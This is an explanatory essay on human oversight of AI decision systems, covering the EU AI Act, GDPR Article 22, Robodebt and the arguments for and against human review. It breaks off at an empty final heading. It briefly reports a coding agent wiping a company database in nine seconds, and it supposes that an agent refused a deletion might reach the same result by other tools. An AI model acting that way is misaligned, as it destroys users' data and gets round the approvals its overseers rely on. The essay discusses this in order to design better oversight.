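# Human oversight of AI decisions: when to rely on data, when on human judgement, and how to make the oversight work

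## What it means to oversee an AI decision

In human oversight of AI, an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene in it, so that its use does less harm. Banks, hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare offices now use AI systems to score people, recommend actions and sometimes take those actions. Lawmakers have responded by calling for human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems for as long as they are in use. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have dealt for decades with the similar problem of having people watch over machines that do a job.

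A hypothetical lender decides 10,000 loan applications a month. It uses a scoring model, a statistical formula that uses recorded facts about an applicant (income, existing debts, past repayments) to estimate how likely that person is to repay. The lender approves loans that score above a cut-off and refuses those below it. Before it had the model, loan officers decided every application, and two officers could give the same applicant different answers. The lender now wants some of those officers to act as reviewers, who check the model's output and can change or stop it. The reviewers' job depends on how much of the decision the lender has handed to the model.

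### Systems that advise, decide or act

The lender could use the score only as advice, with an officer reading it alongside the application and then making the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a judge who consults a recidivism score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge still decides the sentence or parole, weighing the score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case.

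However, a tool meant only to advise can end up making the decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool called HART that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Frequent agreement doesn't prove that officers deferred to the tool, since a competent officer and a sound tool would agree most of the time anyway. Still, the EDPS concludes from such cases that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and oversee it accordingly.

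Other systems decide without anyone weighing the case. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. If the invented lender worked this way, a score below the cut-off would trigger a refusal letter, and no officer would open the file unless the lender had arranged this.

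An AI agent also carries out what it has decided. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach a goal. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that coordinate over longer periods. Agents are hard to oversee because nobody writes down their steps beforehand. As *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains, a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the agent runs. A task may take a handful of steps or thousands, and the result of an early step feeds into later ones. At the lender, an agent might request a missing payslip, query a credit bureau, score the application, send the offer and pay out the money. If it misread the payslip, the error would carry into every later step.

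Agents can also act very fast. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A person watching the screen would hardly have had time to read the command. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the broader concern that the more autonomy agents have, the harder it is for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

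Most UK financial firms have so far kept AI agents close to an advisory role. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that agents supported human decisions at 80% of these firms, executed actions within predefined rules at 46%, and needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. (A firm can have several sorts of agent, so the shares overlap.) Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

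### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by 20 researchers in computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, gives the most useful definition of oversight. It is "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

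Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal isn't overseeing anything. The organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes a broad sense of oversight, which includes anyone who checks or adapts an AI output in the course of their work, from a narrower one, which covers personnel who oversee a system while it runs. Somebody must still decide how much risk the word "sufficiently" allows, and Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Because the test is harm, employing a reviewer is not in itself proof of oversight.

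Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat it as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong, among many cases where nothing is, and steps in once the evidence is strong enough. The cue has to reach the reviewer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

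Suppose an applicant to the lender typed a monthly salary into the box for annual income, and the model refused the loan. If the reviewer's screen shows only the score and the word "refuse", the reviewer has no cue that something is wrong. If the screen shows forty fields, a tired reviewer may overlook the low income. A reviewer who does notice it may think the applicant is poor and miss the typing error. Each failure needs a different fix, and more training would not help a reviewer whose screen doesn't show the income.

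Monitoring covers patterns as well as individual cases, because some problems don't show up in any single file. If the model began to refuse more applicants from one region, each refusal might look defensible, and only someone who followed the totals over weeks would see the change.

Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting the process, flagging a case or passing it upwards, or retraining or redesigning the system. The person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must still be possible. A loan officer who spots a wrong refusal after the letter has gone out can only try to repair the error. An officer who expects blame for every approved loan that goes bad may notice a wrong refusal and let it stand. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power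 to do so.

Oversight can be real even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. A reviewer who reads a sound refusal and lets it stand has done the job, provided they would have stopped an unsound one.

### How oversight differs from use, explanation and audit

A person who uses an AI tool does a task with it, while an overseer monitors how the task goes. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, radiologists use a system that highlights possible bleeding on brain scans, and they make the diagnosis. A senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for decline in the system's performance are overseers. One person can hold both roles. For example, a radiologist who rejects a false alarm and reports the pattern has both used the tool and overseen it.

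Baum and Laux, who also co-wrote the Gaube paper, are warier of the double role. They interpret a person "in the loop" as someone whose contribution the process needs before it can produce any decision, and a person "on the loop" as someone who stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging it, is part of the process but doesn't oversee it. In this kind of nominal review, a person formally approves the case but the system's output decides it. Even a conscientious person who runs a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. That is a reason for the lender to have somebody other than the deciding officer look at a share of the decisions, though a small firm may have nobody else to ask.

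Explaining a decision is a separate duty, and it serves the person affected. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data was used in the automated decision and how. It suggested that the company could say how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm would not be enough. Such an explanation helps the customer contest a refusal, but the refusal stands until someone with authority changes it.

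Reviewers can also use explanations, but they still have to judge the recommendation themselves, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong recommendation harder to reject. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper, some with a machine's recommendation and an explanation of it. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

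Auditing a company mostly means examining its records, policies and results after the fact and reporting on them. The line between auditing and oversight is less clear here. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then step in before the output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues also count as overseers the developer who tracks a model's performance over weeks and retrains it, and the compliance officer who can order the retraining. It seems sensible to call a review oversight if its findings change how the system runs. If the lender's staff study last month's refusals and correct the model, they are overseeing it. An auditor who confirms that the lender has a written review policy has made a useful check, but it leaves every wrong refusal in place.

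### Data, intuition and overrides

A data-driven decision is one made by applying an explicit rule, a statistical model or an AI system to recorded data. The method can be as simple as "refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year", which a clerk could apply by hand. Like the lender's model, this rule always gives the same answer for the same record.

Intuition is a judgement that comes quickly from experience, and the person cannot fully explain how they reached it. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may sense that something is wrong with an application before being able to say what. Human judgement includes intuition, but also reasoning that a colleague could repeat, such as comparing a payslip with a bank statement and finding that the figures disagree.

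Private information is any fact relevant to the case that the person has and the model does not, whether or not it is confidential. For example, an applicant may have phoned to say that they start a new job on the first of the month, which the form has no box for. Private information differs from intuition, which is a way of reaching a view and can give an officer a strong hunch without any extra facts. The two are easily confused because either can lead an officer to disagree with the score.

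An officer overrides the model when they replace its "refuse" with "approve", or the reverse. Under the AI Act, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". An override is one form of intervention, and switching the model off for a day is another. The term doesn't imply that the officer was right, since an officer can also override a correct decision. The opposite mistake, accepting an automated output even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it, is called automation bias.

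### The cost of putting people back

The lender wanted a model largely because it would give two applicants with identical records the same answer, at any branch and at any hour. But the model also makes mistakes, so the lender adds reviewers to correct it. The reviewers differ from one another, get tired and have prejudices of their own, so they bring back some of the inconsistency and bias that the model was meant to remove.

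The EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that a system combining humans and AI can have the worst of both worlds, in which "human bias undermines algorithmic consistency". It also describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system that was not, and others saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is discouraging for any lender that counts on its officers to catch discriminatory refusals. The finding is less relevant to accuracy, because an officer who knows about the new job may still improve on the score.

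Suppose the reviewers override 100 of the month's 10,000 decisions. If 70 of those overrides correct a wrong decision and 30 reverse a right one, the lender ends the month with 40 fewer errors than the model would have made alone. If only 30 correct a wrong decision and 70 reverse a right one, it ends with 40 more. There are 100 overrides in both cases, so a manager can't tell from that number alone whether the reviewers reduced errors or added them.

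## Decide why a person is needed: the arguments and the objections

A lender might want human reviewers to reduce errors, to answer for refusals, or to listen when an applicant explains a gap in earnings. Each purpose requires different work. An officer who rechecks a random sample of refusals may find a fault in the model without ever speaking to an applicant, while one who phones everyone who complains may never notice that refusals in one region have doubled. If the lender doesn't decide what it needs, it will probably get the cheapest form of review, usually a person clicking "approve".

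### Errors that repeat in every case

The most common argument for oversight is that designers can't foresee every case their system will handle. Because the system treats similar records alike, it repeats an error in every case of the same kind. A person watching the system can notice the error and stop it early. The argument assumes that this person corrects more decisions than they spoil.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how quickly one error can spread. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Recipients had to declare their earnings every fortnight, and their legal entitlement depended on what they earned in that fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided the year's income by 26 and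 automatically raised a debt where the result differed from what the person had declared.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging those earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The person truthfully declared zero income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the department's method would show A$13,000 in undeclared income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

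The department had matched these records for years, but staff had checked the results. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for more precise payment details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the figures online. In its own pilots, only about 40% of people had got in touch. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

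Yet Robodebt does little to support the premise about unforeseen failures. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later set aside individual debts because an average could not, on its own, prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services redid those cases and kept averaging in the others. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. Many people had found the error, but averaging continued until November 2019 because most of them had no power to stop it and the people with that power defended the scheme.

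A reviewer on every file might not have helped either. Officials had chosen the averaging rule and the software applied it, so a clerk told to check each debt against the rule would have passed most of them. The old compliance officers did better because they could get evidence from employers that wasn't in the tax record. The error argument therefore seems to justify checking a sample of cases against evidence the system doesn't use, and having a person who follows the overall results and has the authority to halt the system.

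The premise that reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil is harder to satisfy. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects wrong outputs, or the person and the system together outperform either alone. If the lender's model is already more accurate than its officers, reviewers can raise accuracy only in the third way.

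In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq reviews the evidence and finds that human review generally seems to increase the total number of errors. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave up the tool under community pressure and let people choose where to dig, which was far less successful and left more bad pipes in place. The lender would need to measure whether its own overrides reduce errors before it could use that argument to justify reviewing every file.

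### Somebody to answer for the result

Even a reviewer who catches few errors might be worth having if somebody must answer for what the system does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody answerable for what they do. Traditionally, we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for the consequences of its operation. But a machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. If people are responsible only for what they could have predicted, nobody is responsible when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up these machines, so society would have to face the gap in responsibility.

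The weak step in the argument is the inference that people aren't responsible for what they can't predict. A lender that can't predict which applicants its model will wrongly refuse can still predict that the model will wrongly refuse some, and the lender chose to use it anyway. We hold dog owners responsible for what their dogs do on much the same grounds. It can also be hard to find anyone who will take responsibility when no machine learning is involved. Robodebt used simple division, and the Royal Commission could trace it to the officials who devised it and the ministers who took it to Cabinet. But while the scheme was running, a recipient with a wrong debt could hardly find anyone to take responsibility for it.

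Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions that an autonomous system must meet to remain under human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. "Tracing" requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that this person must have understood the system's behaviour and been able to influence it.

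The lender refuses people because they are unlikely to repay. An applicant who typed a monthly salary into the box for annual income may be able to repay, so a model that refuses this person fails to track the lender's reason. Tracing would fail if nobody at the lender had approved the model, or if the manager who approved it did not know how it treated unusual incomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case in which both tracking and tracing failed. A ration shop in India denied somebody food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system took no account of India's constitutional commitment to food, and no particular person really answered for the refusal.

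Neither condition requires a reviewer on every file, since the person at the end of the trace may be a designer or a manager. Adding a reviewer can make matters worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

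A loan officer who has forty seconds for each file and sees only the score can't understand the decision and has no real chance to change it. Yet when a newspaper reports an outrageous refusal, the lender can point to the officer's signature. If the lender wants someone to be responsible for decisions, it should name an owner for the system who knows how it works and can suspend it, and hold reviewers responsible only for what they could have seen and changed. It can test this arrangement on a past failure by asking what the named owner knew at the time and could have done.

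### A decision on one's own facts

An applicant may accept that a model is accurate and that someone is accountable for it, and still feel wronged. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace’s Demon and the Rule of Succession*, reports an experiment in which participants judged hypothetical automated decisions. In one case, a model trained on data about earlier borrowers refused a man a loan. One participant thought it was unfair to compare the man with other people and look at the statistics, because "He isn't the same person".

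This complaint appeals to what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice, the idea that one should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. A statistical model works by generalising from previous cases, so if people have a claim to individual justice, only human judgement can meet it.

An obvious reply is to add more data. If officers would make an exception for applicants who are about to start a new job, the lender can put a box for this on the form and retrain the model. Binns answers that the necessary data may never exist. For example, a lender may never have lent to people with low scores, so it can't learn from its own records which of them would have repaid.

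It is less clear that people avoid generalising. An officer who approves the applicant with the new job probably relies on a belief about how such customers usually behave. Huq likewise doubts that human decision-makers always have individualised evidence and that machines never do. But an officer can consider a fact that nobody thought to put on the form. This is a more modest benefit than individual justice, but it probably matters more to a refused applicant.

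Huq denies that even this benefit justifies a general right to a human decision. The article discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. But Huq argues that we have to consider everyone who would use a right to human review, not only people like Taylor. Wealth, knowledge and social class are likely to influence who appeals, and many who appeal will have no good case. The reviewer then has no easy way to tell the true stories from the false ones. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's deservedly low grades and get them raised.

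Suppose 100 refused applicants appeal to the lender, and the model was wrong about 20 of them and right about 80. The reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals, which is 16, and 25% of the right ones, which is 20. The reviewer can clearly tell good cases from bad, yet the lender ends up with 24 errors instead of 20. If the model had been wrong about 60 of the 100, the same reviewer would have corrected 48 errors and made 10. Whether review reduces errors therefore depends on how many of the people who appeal were wrongly refused, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

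Huq also argues that a human reviewer has nothing to add where the law lists exactly which facts count, because no other fact can change the outcome. And if reviewers keep finding something the model has missed, Huq argues, the organisation should improve the model for everyone instead of helping only those who complain. Huq would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common standards of performance.

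This argument is persuasive about where an organisation should put most of its effort, but it offers less to the person about whom a good tool has made a mistake. Huq says that an error is not in itself a wrong, and points out that criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions by convicting on proof beyond reasonable doubt. But criminal courts also hear appeals, which give a wrongly convicted person a way to challenge the error.

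*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes a middle position and proposes judging such rules by individualization, uncertainty and harm. The lender would ask how far the model takes account of this applicant's circumstances, how uncertain its estimate is, and how much a mistaken refusal would hurt. A self-employed mortgage applicant whose income resembles that of few earlier borrowers has a strong claim to a reviewer, while someone with fifteen years of account history who wants a slightly larger overdraft has a weaker one.

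Binns warns that human judgement can itself create inequity if some people get it and others don't. So the lender shouldn't review only the cases that applicants appeal. It could also send reviewers the files that fall just below the cut-off or lack important data.

### Choices about values, and the wish to be heard

A housing office has one flat and two families who need it. One family has waited four years, and the other has waited one year and has a sick child. Records can show how long each has waited, and a model might predict how the flat would affect the child's health, but neither can determine how many years of waiting the child's illness should outweigh. The families can reasonably want that choice to be made by a person who must justify it to them.

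Choices like this are often hidden in a system's design. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that systems represent need as a predicted cost and merit as a score, and that choosing these stand-ins involves value judgements as well as technical ones. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. Even Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and also sees some merit in vagueness. A machine-learning tool needs a fully specified goal, but a person can work with an open-ended one, which may let the law develop as new cases come up.

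For a lender, the argument from values is mostly a reason to have accountable people set and revisit the goal and the cut-off for approving loans, rather than to have a person check each output. The cut-off already reflects how many bad loans the lender will accept in order to approve more good customers. A loan officer who quietly applies a different trade-off to one applicant treats the others unequally. In criminal sentencing, however, the considerations that a judge has to weigh vary from one defendant to the next, so a person has to do the weighing each time.

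People's wish to be heard is a separate reason to involve a person. Some evidence for it comes from an experiment on predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as fairest, ahead of decisions left entirely to people's discretion, and rated fully machine-based decisions lowest. Participants' beliefs about the accuracy of each arrangement explained part of the difference.

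Such ratings are weak evidence that an arrangement is fair. A participant who reads that people are heavily involved doesn't learn whether those people catch any errors, so a nominal review could presumably get the same score as a real one. People may also sometimes prefer a machine. Huq mentions Woebot, an automated therapist whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people might feel less stigma claiming welfare at a screen than in front of an official.

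Ji makes a more useful demand. Researchers usually ask whether the judge, doctor or recruiter overseeing an AI system exercises sound judgement with its help. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to the decision has a chance to understand, question and reshape it. That suggests a hearing before the decision becomes final, in front of someone with the power to change it rather than a sympathetic call-centre worker who can only read out the refusal.

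### Actions that nobody can undo

A lender can usually reverse a wrong decision to refuse a loan, but an AI agent's actions may be irreversible. The agent may also finish before anybody looks, as when the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. If an action would do permanent harm, oversight can reduce that harm only if somebody must approve the action beforehand.

The value of approving an action beforehand depends heavily on whether its harm can be undone. Suppose the lender uses an agent to delete old customer files, and one deletion in 200 is a mistake that takes staff 40 hours to put right. A reviewer who approves each deletion beforehand catches half of the mistakes. This saves an average of six minutes of work per deletion (2,400 minutes, divided by 200 and then by 2), so the approval is worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. Now suppose the lender keeps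 a backup, and restoring a file takes ten minutes. The approval then saves one and a half seconds per deletion, and no one could read the request in that time. The argument supports prior approval only for actions that the organisation can't make reversible, and making them reversible will often be a better use of its effort.

Human involvement is sometimes useful because it slows decisions down. Huq, who rejects most arguments for a human role, accepts that keeping a person involved in lethal drone strikes might keep the number of strikes from rising rapidly.

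There is little hard evidence on how well prior approval works for agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) finds "directional support" for human approval gates but no strong evidence. It suggests checking whether the reviewer receives the required evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The last two are especially important for agents because, if a reviewer refuses a deletion, an agent with access to other tools might try to reach the same result another way.

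### The objection that people can't do the job

All of these arguments assume that people can oversee these systems. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people work with such tools. The evidence suggested that people generally can't perform the functions the policies give them.

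Green sees a second flaw that follows from this. A policy that promises human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool, because the oversight appears to deal with the danger even though the tool's faults remain. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. On this view, ineffective oversight is worse than none, since without it the agency might have had to fix the tool or give it up.

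In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges could still look at the score, but they had to make the decision themselves. This restriction doesn't improve the score, and it relies on judges being able to give the right weight to a number they have already seen. Busier reviewers also face time pressure. Green notes in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

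Green's remedy is to require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable, but argues that its quality depends more on relationships among people than on one person's interaction with a system. Professionals build their expertise by consulting and disagreeing with one another. If an AI system's output looks certain, they may stop asking colleagues for advice and become worse at spotting the system's errors. Banks also wants professionals to work with developers and with the people their decisions affect. This argument is plausible, and it would explain why a reviewer working alone still fails even with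 a well-designed interface. But it is a theory of what might work better, so an agency that adopted it would still need to provide the evidence Green asks for.

Solove and Matsumi agree with Green that people often review algorithms badly, but they reject the conclusion that machines should replace flawed humans. They argue that decisions about people have moral and emotional aspects that algorithms are not ready to handle. Their position is compatible with Green's, because an organisation can have people decide without the tool if neither the tool alone nor the tool with a reviewer is good enough.

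The most serious difficulty for Green's proposal is that an agency keeps using its existing method while it gathers proof, and nobody may ever have tested that method. Flint's residents would have been better off with a tool that worked, even if the city had never shown that its staff could oversee it. A fairer rule would also require evidence about the old method and compare the two. The lender would then have to find out how often its officers used to be wrong before measuring how often the model and its reviewers are wrong.

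Green's evidence undermines the claim that a reviewer will catch the system's errors, but it is less relevant to whether an applicant should get a hearing or whether a named manager should answer for the model. An organisation can have good reasons for both even if its reviewers rarely spot a wrong score, as long as it doesn't present either as protection against such errors.

Green's demand for proof is still justified despite these replies, but the proof has to fit the purpose of the oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers reject outputs, how long they spend on each review, and whether they are free to decide. It adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, so somebody also has to read individual cases. A low number of appeals is not necessarily a good sign either, because people may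 not know how to appeal or may fear that appealing will count against them. The table lists what each purpose requires and what evidence would show that the organisation has achieved it.

| Purpose | Form of oversight it requires | Evidence that it meets the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | Checks on a sample of cases, using evidence the system lacks; a person who follows overall results and can halt the system | Reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil; when they report a pattern of errors, the organisation changes or halts the system |
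| Answer for results | A named owner who understands the system and can change or suspend it | In past failures or drills, the owner had the relevant facts in time and could act on them |
| Decide on a person's own facts | A reviewer who can consider new facts and depart from the model, mainly where uncertainty and potential harm are high | New facts change outcomes; most reversals turn out to be right; poorer and less educated people get reviews too |
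| Make value choices | Accountable people who set the goal and cut-off; a person who decides each case where the considerations vary | A record of who made each choice and why, and of later revisions |
| Hear those affected | A hearing before the decision is final, with someone who can change it | People know about the hearing and can use it; some hearings change the result |
| Prevent irreversible harm | Approval before the action, for actions the organisation can't make reversible | The reviewer gets the evidence in time; test refusals block every route; modified actions come back for approval |

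## Find out what the law requires

The law may require an organisation to involve people in decisions, whether or not it has its own reasons to. In Europe, the laws that matter most are data protection law and the EU's AI Act, and a lender in the EU has to check both. Data protection law limits significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and those limits don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. The AI Act regulates the system itself. It requires human oversight of every "high-risk" system, even one that only advises, so adding a person to the decision doesn't exempt an organisation from the Act.

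### Is it a decision, and is it significant?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for it to apply: there is a decision about an individual, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. UK law has the same conditions. If any of them is missing, these rules don't apply, but the rest of data protection law still does.

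The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a decision in automated decision-making (ADM) involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). A shop's system that rejects certain payment cards doesn't make a decision in this sense, because the business chose in advance which cards to accept. A lettings platform does make one if it analyses somebody's rental history and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease.

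The lender's model evaluates applicants, so it makes decisions. The rule "refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year" is harder to classify, because a manager set it but the result depends on the applicant's own record. An agency could similarly argue that Robodebt's income averaging merely applied a rule that officials had already set. Relying on that argument would be unwise for any rule that can seriously harm people.

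A score can also be a decision when a different company acts on it. The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that, if SCHUFA was right, OQ could be left without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

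The Court of Justice decided that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It based this on the finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The article therefore binds an organisation even if nobody complains.

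The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that passed from one company to another, but its reasoning may also cause problems for a lender that uses its own model. If loan officers refuse almost everyone below the cut-off and consider nothing else, it probably doesn't help that they work for the firm that built the model. However, the Court set no percentage for "strongly", and frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that officers defer to the model. A lender that wants to show its officers really decide will need records of what they considered.

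A decision is significant if it changes someone's legal position, as a visa refusal or a fine does, or has a comparable effect on their life. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The ICO thinks film recommendations won't usually be significant. Some decisions are significant only for some people. A frozen bank account might be a nuisance to a customer with savings elsewhere but leave another unable to pay the rent. Unless an organisation is confident that it can tell which people would be significantly affected, the ICO wants it to protect everyone subject to the decision.

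### When is a person's involvement meaningful?

The remaining condition is that the decision is solely automated. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or financial situation. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

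The ICO fills the gap with a list of criteria. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. The ICO consulted on this guidance until 29 May 2026 and it is still a draft, so the details may change.

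Spot checks are therefore not enough. If the lender's reviewers examine 200 of the month's 10,000 applications before the letters go out, they may well find a fault in the model, but the other 9,800 decisions are still solely automated.

Human involvement also has to come at the right time to be meaningful. The ICO describes a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. A person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result, which is too late. The people who designed the model were involved too early, and an employee who only types in the data doesn't influence the decision. But an HR manager who reviews clocking-in records before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved.

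These criteria all concern what reviewers do and are able to do, and none requires that decisions get better. The EDPS, which stresses that it is not interpreting the law, calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. A loan officer who reads every file with care and has full authority, but mostly overturns correct refusals, could satisfy the ICO's criteria and fail the EDPS's.

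In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that the mere presence of a person is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

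The committee's standard is stricter than the ICO's list, since an officer who sees the score before opening the file may never form an independent view. That standard is not yet law. The committee also recommended an AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. The deadline for the government's response passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International.

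### What if the decision is solely automated?

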